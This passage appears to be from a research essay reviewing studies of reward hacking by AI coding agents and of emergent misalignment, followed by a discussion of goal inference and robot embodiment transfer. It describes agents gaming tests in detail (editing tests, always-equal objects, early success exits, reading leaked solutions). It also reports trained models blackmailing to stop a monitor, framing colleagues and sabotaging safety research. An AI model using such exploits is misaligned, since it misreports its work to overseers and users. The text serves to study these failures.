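Models with identical tools also behaved very differently. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and the first stage of their training, but V3 then learned mostly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of the standard tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other details, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a consistent result, that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised exploit rates across eight environments. A model's training affects how often it takes the shortcuts that its interface makes available.

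### Seeing the tests and editing them

Thaman's tasks always had an honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed it by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told agents to follow the instructions. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats. When tasks from real software projects were given tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time.

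The agents cheated mainly by editing the tests, making their code treat unequal values as equal, making a function return different results on successive calls, or writing special cases for the inputs they saw in the tests.

By default, agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. In a read-only condition, the researchers undid any edits to the tests before scoring. Agents did well on the solvable tasks again and could cheat only by the three methods that didn't involve editing tests. The read-only condition worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, since more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating consisted of editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14% of the time, so they had more alternatives left when their edits were undone.

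Newer models also benefit from seeing tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents carried out a series of requests on the same program. Letting the agents see the tests for earlier requests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by four to five percentage points, partly because the tests revealed names and conventions that later work relied on. Hiding tests to prevent cheating therefore also reduces legitimate performance somewhat.

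Hiding the tests reduced exploits in *ImpossibleBench*, but hidden checks seem to have increased them in Thaman's chains. The difference may depend on whether agents could still see the shortcuts. An agent has to know what a faulty test requires to satisfy it, so hiding the test removes the shortcut. In Thaman's chains, agents could still see the shortcuts but couldn't use the hidden data to check honest work.

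The two benchmarks' results also differ on how task difficulty affects cheating. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. But no agent can pass an impossible task honestly, however easy the original was, and an agent may need to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it. Thaman, by contrast, made honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts about as easy as before.

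The wording of instructions can matter as much as tool access. On a set of shorter programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction, but 1% of the time with the same tools when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test.

### Giving the agent another way out

Giving agents an extra action can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

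Flagging a task passes no tests, so unlike the trolley in the blue-blocks example, it does not raise the score. A model that cared only about passing tests would have no reason to flag a task, so the result is some evidence that GPT-5 and o3 were not pursuing that goal alone. However, the agents had received an instruction to flag errors and may simply have followed it.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tried to separate the effect of a reporting tool from that of a written policy. Eight models that had already shown some tendency to cheat worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests. With neither the tool nor the policy, they hardcoded answers or edited the tests in 23.6% of runs. With a tool for reporting problems, the rate was 15.0%. A policy against cheating lowered it to 9.7%, and the tool and policy together lowered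 it to 5.3%, with no detectable loss of correct solutions.

The tool came with advice that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so even the first reduction may be partly due to the wording. The reduction also didn't hold for every model, as Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more often with the tool alone. In Gomez's study, tool access also differed by accident. The three OpenAI models did not have the text editor that the others had, and they made only one of the 95 edits to test files. The missing editor may or may not explain this, since they could still have edited files from the command line.

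### The same model with different shortcuts

If models had a general tendency to cheat, a model that took one shortcut often would presumably take others often too. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with text-based games. They gave agents tools for reading and writing files in addition to the usual moves, so that the action space became

A_E ∪ A_W

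where A_E contains the game's own actions and A_W the file tools. The reward stayed the same. Among the files, the researchers planted solutions, program code with a bug the agent could exploit, and, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions or a file that fed text to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of three-game runs in which five of the 12 models took each shortcut:

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Fed text to the opponent |
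|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 |

No single ranking of the models fits all four columns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never stole solutions but exploited bugs more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so testing for only one of these shortcuts would give a misleading picture of the model. The shortcuts appeared in different games, so differences between the games may explain some of the variation.

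Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found a similar pattern in models from mid-2026. They added a folder of solutions and tests to 89 command-line tasks, with a note describing its contents. When not told to avoid cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of its runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on two existing benchmarks. All four cheated on at least 78% of the impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, but on no more than 2% of those from EvilGenie, the benchmark from which Gomez picked problems with faulty tests.

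Opening a file that contains the solution is weak evidence that an agent intends to deceive. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained a complete solution, then told the user it had done so and offered to redo the task without using the file. An agent trying to fool a grader would have had no reason to mention it.

### Feedback during use

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because its earlier actions and their results remain in the conversation and affect what it does next. In a 2024 paper on feedback loops, Pan, Jones and colleagues used the term *in-context reward hacking* for cases where a model starts to game an objective during use, without further training.

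*COBALT* (2026) describes a by-product of repeated self-improvement, in which a model revises its work to satisfy feedback that is vague or wrong. Its experiments gave models incorrect test cases and let them rewrite their code but not the tests. Recent models often adapted their code to the faulty feedback. Removing permission to edit tests therefore does not prevent this failure, because the model only needs to read the feedback and respond to it. But some of these cases could be mistakes about what the user wants, since the model may believe the incorrect test is right.

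In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38% and the success rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. The feedback helped agents correct honest errors, but agents could also see from it when honest work had not passed.

Longer histories can have larger effects. In one experiment, Roth, Samanta and colleagues let three models play ten games of Wordle in a single conversation, with the solution hidden among the files. Models often played several games before they found it, but once they had read it, they almost always did so again. The researchers call cheating "addictive", but there are simpler explanations. An agent that has found the file knows where to look next time, and in runs where the agent cheated early, it may have been more inclined to cheat from the start.

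### When the shortcut is gone

After Thaman removed the metadata folder, o3 did the work honestly. Other agents have kept looking for shortcuts that were no longer there. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, gave three models 300 tasks based on problems that programmers had already fixed in public software projects. They ran every model with and without network access, and a panel of language models judged whether each run had tried to obtain the existing fix:

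| Model | Network | Tried to obtain the fix | Succeeded | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 60.7% | 43.8% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 58.7% | 25.2% | 71.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | On | 84.7% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Off | 83.3% | 23.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | On | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Off | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% |

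Turning off the network barely changed how often agents tried to use it. Until a request fails, an agent has the same observations whether the network is on or off, so a fixed policy will behave the same way.

With the network off, the share of Qwen's runs that searched the project's local history for later versions rose from about 20% to 39%, and the share that tried to reconstruct the fix from memory rose from 33% to 57%. Searching the history never worked, because the researchers had deleted the later versions, but recalling the fix often did. On a second set of tasks, DeepSeek's rate of successful exploits rose from 17.4% to 24.0% when it lost the network. These figures for successful recall are uncertain, because people who checked a sample of Qwen's runs without a network agreed with the judges about success only 70% of the time.

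An instruction to work independently had a much larger effect on attempts. It reduced them to between 9% and 15% for all three models, with or without the network.

Gui blocked more routes at once. The agents could read files but not change them, they had no network access, and the project's history contained no trace of the fix. Gui ran each model three times on each of 20 hard tasks from three large software projects. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, particularly on the hardest tasks. Some started with the project's history, then searched the raw storage behind it, and finally searched the whole file system. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. The only such behaviour Gui recorded from it was checking the installed software packages during a task about fixing a build failure, which was reasonable.

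Gui interprets the searches as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer had leaked. A single search would not be enough to show this, because an agent has to look before it can know that a file is missing. Searching one type of storage after another is more suggestive, though an agent that wanted only to solve the user's problem might do the same when it got stuck. Gui neither trained the models nor compared versions trained with and without such leaks, so the experiment cannot show which kind of environment produced the habit.

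## Does training through tools change what a language model aims at elsewhere?

To find out where a habit such as searching for leaked answers comes from, researchers have to train a model themselves, vary what it can observe or do during training, and give every version the same evaluations. Some of these should be unrelated to the training task, because a model that learns to exploit faulty coding tests may do nothing similar elsewhere, or it may come to pursue a more general goal, such as high scores or its own advantage.

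### From faulty tests to framing a colleague

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train language models in the company's own coding environments, which had known flaws. The models first learned about the flaws from either hints in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a task) or extra training documents. To exploit the flaws, a program could end the test run with a success signal before any test failed, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a settings file that reports failed tests as passed.

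The models learned to use these exploits in coding tests, and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader bad behaviour. A model given further training on human feedback was still misaligned in some contexts. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that the exploits were acceptable.

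Two teams have since rebuilt the experiment with models that anyone can download. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about the exploits. They trained other copies on a patched version where the exploits didn't work, then ran the same evaluations on all the models. In one, the model is a trading assistant that can fabricate evidence of a human manager breaking the rules. Its firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more manager is caught. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. An automated auditor also staged conversations with the models, and a second program scored the conversations for eight kinds of misbehaviour.

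The original model averages about 0.24 across these ten scores, where higher is worse. The five models that learned to exploit the tests averaged between 0.25 and 0.36, while runs that never learned to do so showed no such increase. Much of the effect came from the blackmail test, which critics consider unrealistic. Without that test, learning to exploit the tests raised the average only from 0.265 to 0.298.

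In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied two families of models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Their control models were trained identically except that the exploits were disabled. The other models hacked consistently but did not consistently become misaligned. One small Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, and a second run that differed only in its random seed did so in 39%. The control for these runs also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so part of the change may have come from reinforcement learning in general. In one setting, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

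Neither comparison quite varied the interface. In the patched environments, a model could still write a program that exits early, but the program no longer passed. The patch is closer to fixing the reward than to removing an action, although the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

### Permission to exploit

The remedy that worked best for MacDiarmid and colleagues, *inoculation prompting*, bears more directly on the learned-goal claim. Developers add a statement to the system prompt during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then remove it before using the model. The tasks, tools and reward stay the same, so the only change during training is to what the model observes.

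Jose and Stastny trained models with a prompt which said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to hack, but on the wider tests they scored about the same as models that had never learned to. So two groups of models learned the same exploit for the same reward but behaved differently elsewhere because their training prompts differed, as the learned-goal claim predicts.

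One could object that a statement of permission is unlike a wider camera or a renamed action because it tells the model what its designers want, and so determines whether using the exploit is disobedient. On this view, the researchers corrected the task specification and only used the interface to convey the correction. I think this is a fair objection to treating the result as evidence about sensors in general. Even so, the model's observations in training affected what carried over, although the reward and the rewarded behaviour did not change.

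The result is also not fully established. Golechha and colleagues trained a small Olmo model under each of six prompts, which ranged from asking for hacks to forbidding them. All six models learned to hack, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. Blackmail and framing a colleague were most common under prompts that permitted hacking, the opposite of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found. However, Golechha and colleagues did only one run per prompt, and a reply in the discussion of their post accepts that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. They also penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour, and later runs suggested that misalignment is more common without this penalty.

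Prohibition has a clearer effect on the exploit itself. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a system prompt that described the exploits and either requested them, prohibited them or took one of three positions in between. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. When the prompt opposed hacking, the models' written reasoning often hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the methods as hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

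Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found similar excuses in a different setting. They trained the model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short written constitution, which included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end, it gave harmful answers to these requests nearly as often as a copy that received the same reward but had never learned the constitution. However, it argued in its reasoning that its rules did not apply in 92% of those answers, compared with 34% for the copy.

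### Why might permission work?

One explanation is that models already associate cheating with bad character, because most of what people write about cheats is unflattering. Training that reinforces cheating may therefore also reinforce the other traits a model has learned to associate with cheats. Permission breaks the association because an agent isn't cheating when it does something it has been told it may do.

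If so, it might be possible to break the association in advance. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment tests, worse than hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. With the blackmail test excluded, learning to hack raised its score by 0.134, about four times the increase for the original model.

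Documents could create a new association, however. One model read a different set of documents, which claimed that models that hack also judge actions by their consequences. After it learned to hack, it started to reason this way about ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but can't override an old one. If the model's answers to questions are a good guide to what it believes, the result counts against a simple version of the first explanation, in which the model only has to believe that hacking is fine.

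A second explanation is that if the prompt already makes a model hack, training can raise the reward without changing how the model behaves when the prompt is absent. This doesn't require the model to have any view about cheating. Two observations in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fit this explanation. The method of choosing a good prompt failed with a model that did not already follow the instruction to hack, and preliminary experiments suggested that inoculation may wear off with longer training. A third observation fits less well, because some prompts that produced equal amounts of flattery differed greatly in how well they prevented it later.

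*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gets a similar effect without an inoculation prompt. It adds temporary weights that induce the unwanted trait during training, then discards them. This strongly suppressed the trait, although the simplest version also lost more of the desired behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Since nobody gave these models permission to show the trait, permission can't be essential to every form of inoculation, though it may still matter when the inoculation is a prompt.

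The third, less reassuring explanation is that training may have taught the model to misbehave only when it sees something like the training prompt, so that ordinary tests miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that Riché and Warncke had earlier found that a fixed training prompt can make desired traits conditional on the prompt too.

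The format of a request can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80% ordinary conversations and 20% programs with hidden security flaws. The trained model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as a Python string, as if filling in code, the rate was 22.3%.

These experiments trained models on example answers, not with reinforcement learning. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the model itself produced the examples, as it does in reinforcement learning. So it is hard to say how much of the benefit MacDiarmid and colleagues found was of this kind. If all of it was, permission changed when the model misbehaves, which weakens the case that it learned a different goal. To check, one could train some models with permission and some without, then test both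 groups with several prompts that resemble the training prompt.

### Training with write access to the tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, more clearly changed the action space. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems from LeetCode. A model received 0.5 points if its program compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. In one condition, the model's answer could also replace the function that ran the tests, though the researchers never suggested this to the model.

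With this access, training went through three phases. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with statements that only printed a message, so nothing could fail. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

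Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest work brought too little reward. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which also gave models write access to their tests, reports that even models capable of solving its maths problems abandoned honest solutions for the exploit. Being able to solve the problems therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do so honestly, and may help only if honest work is rewarded about as reliably as cheating.

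After training, Wu and Tang gave all the models write access and counted how often they hacked. They then removed the access and measured how many problems the models could solve, both on LeetCode and on another set of programming problems, HumanEval:

| Model | Write access in training | Hacked when able to | Solved, LeetCode | Solved, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
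| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |

This is an interface swap. Both groups had the same problems, scoring formula and test-time interface, yet one almost always hacked and the other almost never did, so the difference must come from training.

It is less clear that the two groups had different goals. After training with write access, Phi-4-mini lost 92% of its ability to solve LeetCode problems, but only 16% of its ability on HumanEval. A general aversion to honest work would probably have caused a larger loss on HumanEval. A habit of answering LeetCode problems with a fake test would explain the figures better, though HumanEval is also much easier for these models. Wu and Tang did not test whether the models had become more deceptive or selfish outside programming.

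To look inside the models, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in the model's internal activity to define a "shortcut" direction. They did the same for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. Activity along the shortcut direction rose as hacking increased, while the other two directions showed a weaker and less consistent pattern. This suggests that the models were learning to take an easy route rather than to deceive anyone. But the measurements came from the same programming problems, so we can't tell from them whether the models would look for easy routes elsewhere.

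The shortcut direction also gave Wu and Tang a way to discourage hacking without taking the access away. In their more effective version, an answer with an above-average shortcut score has its reward r changed to

r′ = r(1 − ασ(z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 2, a successful hack that earned 3.5 points and had z = 1 would count as about −1.6. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 15.1%. Write access made the exploit possible, but whether the models learned to rely on it also depended on what the training rewarded. As Wu and Tang point out, it is usually simpler to deny a model access to its tests.

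### Learning to act and forgetting to refuse

None of the training data needs to involve cheating for tool training to have side effects. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless examples of agents using websites or writing code. They then asked the models to carry out both harmless and harmful tasks. These are the results for websites, before and after training:

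| Model | Completed harmless tasks | Completed harmful tasks | Refused harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training. But an agent that has learned to use a website will complete more tasks of every kind, so some of this increase comes from greater skill. Qwen refused harmful tasks more often after training, yet completed four times as many of them as before. Refusal rates are better evidence of a change in what the models were willing to do, and in the website experiments only Llama's fell. In the coding experiments, refusals fell for all five models, from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o mini.

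Even the fall in refusals may have more to do with how Llama habitually begins its responses than with its goals. Before training, all of its refusals on the website tasks began with "I cannot". After training on examples in which agents started tasks immediately, it was much more likely to begin that way too. When Hahm and colleagues made it begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful website task, so it could evidently still refuse. But the same opening also cut its success on harmless website tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%, so it did not simply restore the model's ability to distinguish which tasks to refuse.

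*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before, but when a simple prompt made them search before they could refuse, their searches were much less safe than those of the original models. The reward had favoured searches that closely matched the question, which is helpful only when the question is harmless. Adding a penalty for harmful searches restored the original level of safety without removing the search tool.

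Both studies compare a model with its earlier version, so they can't separate the effect of tools from the effect of further training. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on ordinary maths and medical questions also made models more harmful. Showing that tools matter would require a second group of models trained on the same tasks written out as plain text.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closer to separating these effects by comparing several sets of training examples for agents. All the trained models got worse by a similar amount on general tests of safety and truthfulness, but they differed in how often they misbehaved as agents. Models trained on examples from an agent that had been told to act harmfully remained misaligned even when the researchers filtered out the harmful actions. When the agent had not been told to act harmfully, misalignment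 depended on which model had written the examples. Something in the data other than the visible harmful actions passed on the misalignment, perhaps the choice of words or the order in which the agent used its tools. Training models to use tools can therefore have different effects depending on whose tool use they imitate.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have trained the same model on the same tasks and reward, with and without a given tool, and then tested both versions for broader changes in what they aim at. Wu and Tang come closest, but tested only for the exploit and for programming skill. MacDiarmid and colleagues and the two teams that followed them tested for broader changes, but varied the instructions or whether the exploits were rewarded. The studies of refusals mostly varied the training data or compared models before and after training.

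There is some evidence that what a model learns through a tool can carry over when the tool is absent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained models to answer questions about images with a tool for zooming in. They tested each model repeatedly during training, with and without the tool, and split its progress into two parts:

progress with the tool = progress without the tool + change in the tool's benefit

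Most of the progress was in the first part, so the models had mainly become better at answering without zooming. Khursheed and colleagues found that models trained to hack in coding environments with tools also hacked on similar problems without tools. These results concern a skill and an exploit, respectively, but the same method could test broader aims, for example by measuring how often a model frames a colleague, with and without the tool, at each stage of training.

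A good experiment would also need to separate having a tool from being rewarded for misusing it. In Wu and Tang's experiment, any model that could replace the tests could also earn points by doing so. One could instead train three groups of models on the same programming problems. The first would have no access to the tests. The second could edit the tests, and the edited tests would determine its reward. The third could also edit them and would see its program pass the edited version, but a protected copy would determine its reward. All three would then take the same evaluations of honesty, willingness to refuse and behaviour towards colleagues, using the same tools.

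If only the second group became misaligned, the cause would be the reward for cheating, and write access would matter only because it made cheating possible. If the third group also differed from the first, access to the tests would have changed what the models learned even though misusing it was never rewarded. Each group would need several runs, since in Golechha and colleagues' study, two runs of the same training differed by 26 percentage points in how often the model framed its colleague.

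## Does a learned goal survive a change of interface?

Suppose a robot learns to wash dishes in one kitchen, then moves to another with a new arm and camera and starts putting the dishes in the bin. Its goal may have changed, it may always have had a different goal from the one its designers supposed, or it may have the same goal but be unable to achieve it with the new arm. An observer who sees only the robot's behaviour can easily confuse these cases, especially if the observer is wrong about what else the robot could have done.

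### Mistaking an agent's options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a robot that watches someone shop. The shop sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheaper one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper saw both, so it concludes that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

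The robot uses the same model of choice as Lang and colleagues' study of raters, extended to any number of options. If the shopper has a set of options C, and option c is worth r_θ(c) under hypothesis θ about their goals, they pick c with probability

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

where β again measures how consistently they choose. The robot then updates its hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

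Suppose the robot starts with two hypotheses that it thinks equally likely. In the first, the flashy pack is worth 1 to the shopper and the plain pack 0. In the second, the values are reversed. With β = 1 and both packs in C, the shopper buys the flashy pack with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. After seeing three purchases of the flashy pack, the robot is 95% confident that the shopper prefers it. If C contains only the flashy pack, the shopper buys it with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing about the shopper's preference, however many purchases it sees.

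The same mathematics applies when a person tries to infer a machine's goals. Someone who watches the kitchen robot wash dishes and thinks the bin is open will conclude that the robot prefers washing them to throwing them away. If the bin is locked, the washing is no evidence of this preference.

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage such errors do in simulated grids where some squares contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those they were considering, and a robot inferred from it the penalties for lava and for each step. In one grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean "end". They overlooked a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and demonstrated a long route that ran into it. The robot assumed the person had considered the safe route and rejected it. When it acted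 on what it had inferred, it earned 0.666 less true reward than a robot that knew which routes the person had considered.

Most errors of this kind did less harm. When the researchers drew the two sets of options at random, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tested. They also proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. The worst losses came when each set contained options that the other lacked and the best option overall appeared only in the robot's set. The robot could then take the person's choice for the worst one available and infer the opposite of what they wanted.

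When an agent has just moved to a new interface, its observers can easily assume it still has actions it has lost and miss actions it has gained.

### Goals and rationality

Even an observer who knows all the agent's options has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

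They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because one of the possible planners produces π whatever the reward function is. A robot that always washes the dishes therefore fits all of these descriptions:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Clean dishes | It picks the best action |
| Dirty dishes | It picks the worst action |
| To do whatever it is about to do | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
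| Nothing | It washes dishes regardless |

More evidence reduces other ambiguities about goals. For example, moving the coin showed that the game-playing agent had not learned to aim for it. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent in more situations may not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description, meaning the one produced by the shortest computer program, does not help the observer either. Any description that generates the policy must be roughly as complex as the policy itself, and the descriptions in the last two rows of the table are barely more complex than that. A description that people would find reasonable, with real wants and a realistic list of biases, needs a longer program. Reversing both the wants and the planning, as in the second row, adds hardly any length. This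 part of their argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable description is the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For trained agents, the usual assumption is that an agent that skilfully gets around obstacles is not trying to fail. Shah and colleagues rely on the same idea when they count behaviour as consistent with a goal only if it is competent.

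Testing whether a goal survives an interface swap requires this assumption to hold both before and after the change. Otherwise, an agent that seems to have a new goal may only have become worse at pursuing its old one.

### Where does the agent end?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on a prior choice of reference frame. A frame settles where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could count as causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

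The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. A robot's gripper and a language model's command line can also be classified either way. If they are part of the agent, replacing them creates a different agent, and it is unclear whose goal would have survived. If they are part of the environment, as in Sutton and Barto's textbook, replacing them puts the same agent in a new environment.

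Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. They also mention one non-arbitrary way to choose a frame, which is by how well it predicts and explains what the system does. By this standard, describing the rock as an agent adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

Even if the choice of where to draw the agent's boundary is arbitrary, we can still ask whether a goal survived, as long as we keep the boundary fixed. A passenger's speed is different relative to the train than to the ground, but either measurement will show whether the passenger has started to run. It would be a mistake to change the boundary partway through, for example by attributing a chatbot's refusals to the model but its later use of a tool to a larger system of model, prompt and software. Below, the agent is the trained network, and its tools, body and sensors are outside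 it.

### The same task in another body

Robots provide the most literal test because engineers can move a trained policy to a new body. Most current systems of this kind are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models on data from many robots, but adapting one to a new robot usually still requires new training data or another learned component.

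*LAP* (Zha, 2026) reduces this dependence by expressing low-level movements in ordinary language, so the model's output resembles the text that its underlying vision-language model was trained to produce. The resulting system, LAP-3B, controlled several robots that were not in its training data, without further training. It succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on average, about twice the rate of the strongest earlier models.

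*Cloak* (2026) objects that the grippers in these tests all had two parallel jaws of the same colour, so they looked much the same to the robot's camera. It attributes most of the difficulty of changing bodies to differences in how grippers look, and removes those differences by hiding the gripper from the part of the model that processes images. A policy trained with a single gripper could then use others it had never seen. If *Cloak* is right about the cause, ordinary policies depended on how their grippers looked, much as the pen robot depended on its position readings.

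*KITE* (2026) divides the policy into two parts. The first learns from demonstrations which contacts to make with an object, and is the same for every robot. The second, a decoder, converts the intended contacts into commands for a particular robot. Adding a new robot requires training a new decoder from a description of how that robot moves, but no demonstrations on that robot.

In *KITE*, the learned task carries over to a new body because the designers made the part that learns it independent of the body. So the view that effectors don't affect goals is true of that part by design, at least once its training is over. However, a decision about where to touch a cup is closer to a plan than to a final goal.

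The success rates are also weaker evidence about goals than they might seem. These robots receive an instruction for each task, so one that stacks cups with a new hand has shown only that it can still follow an instruction to stack them. LAP-3B's failures are no easier to interpret, because a robot can misjudge its new fingers and drop a cup while still trying to stack it.

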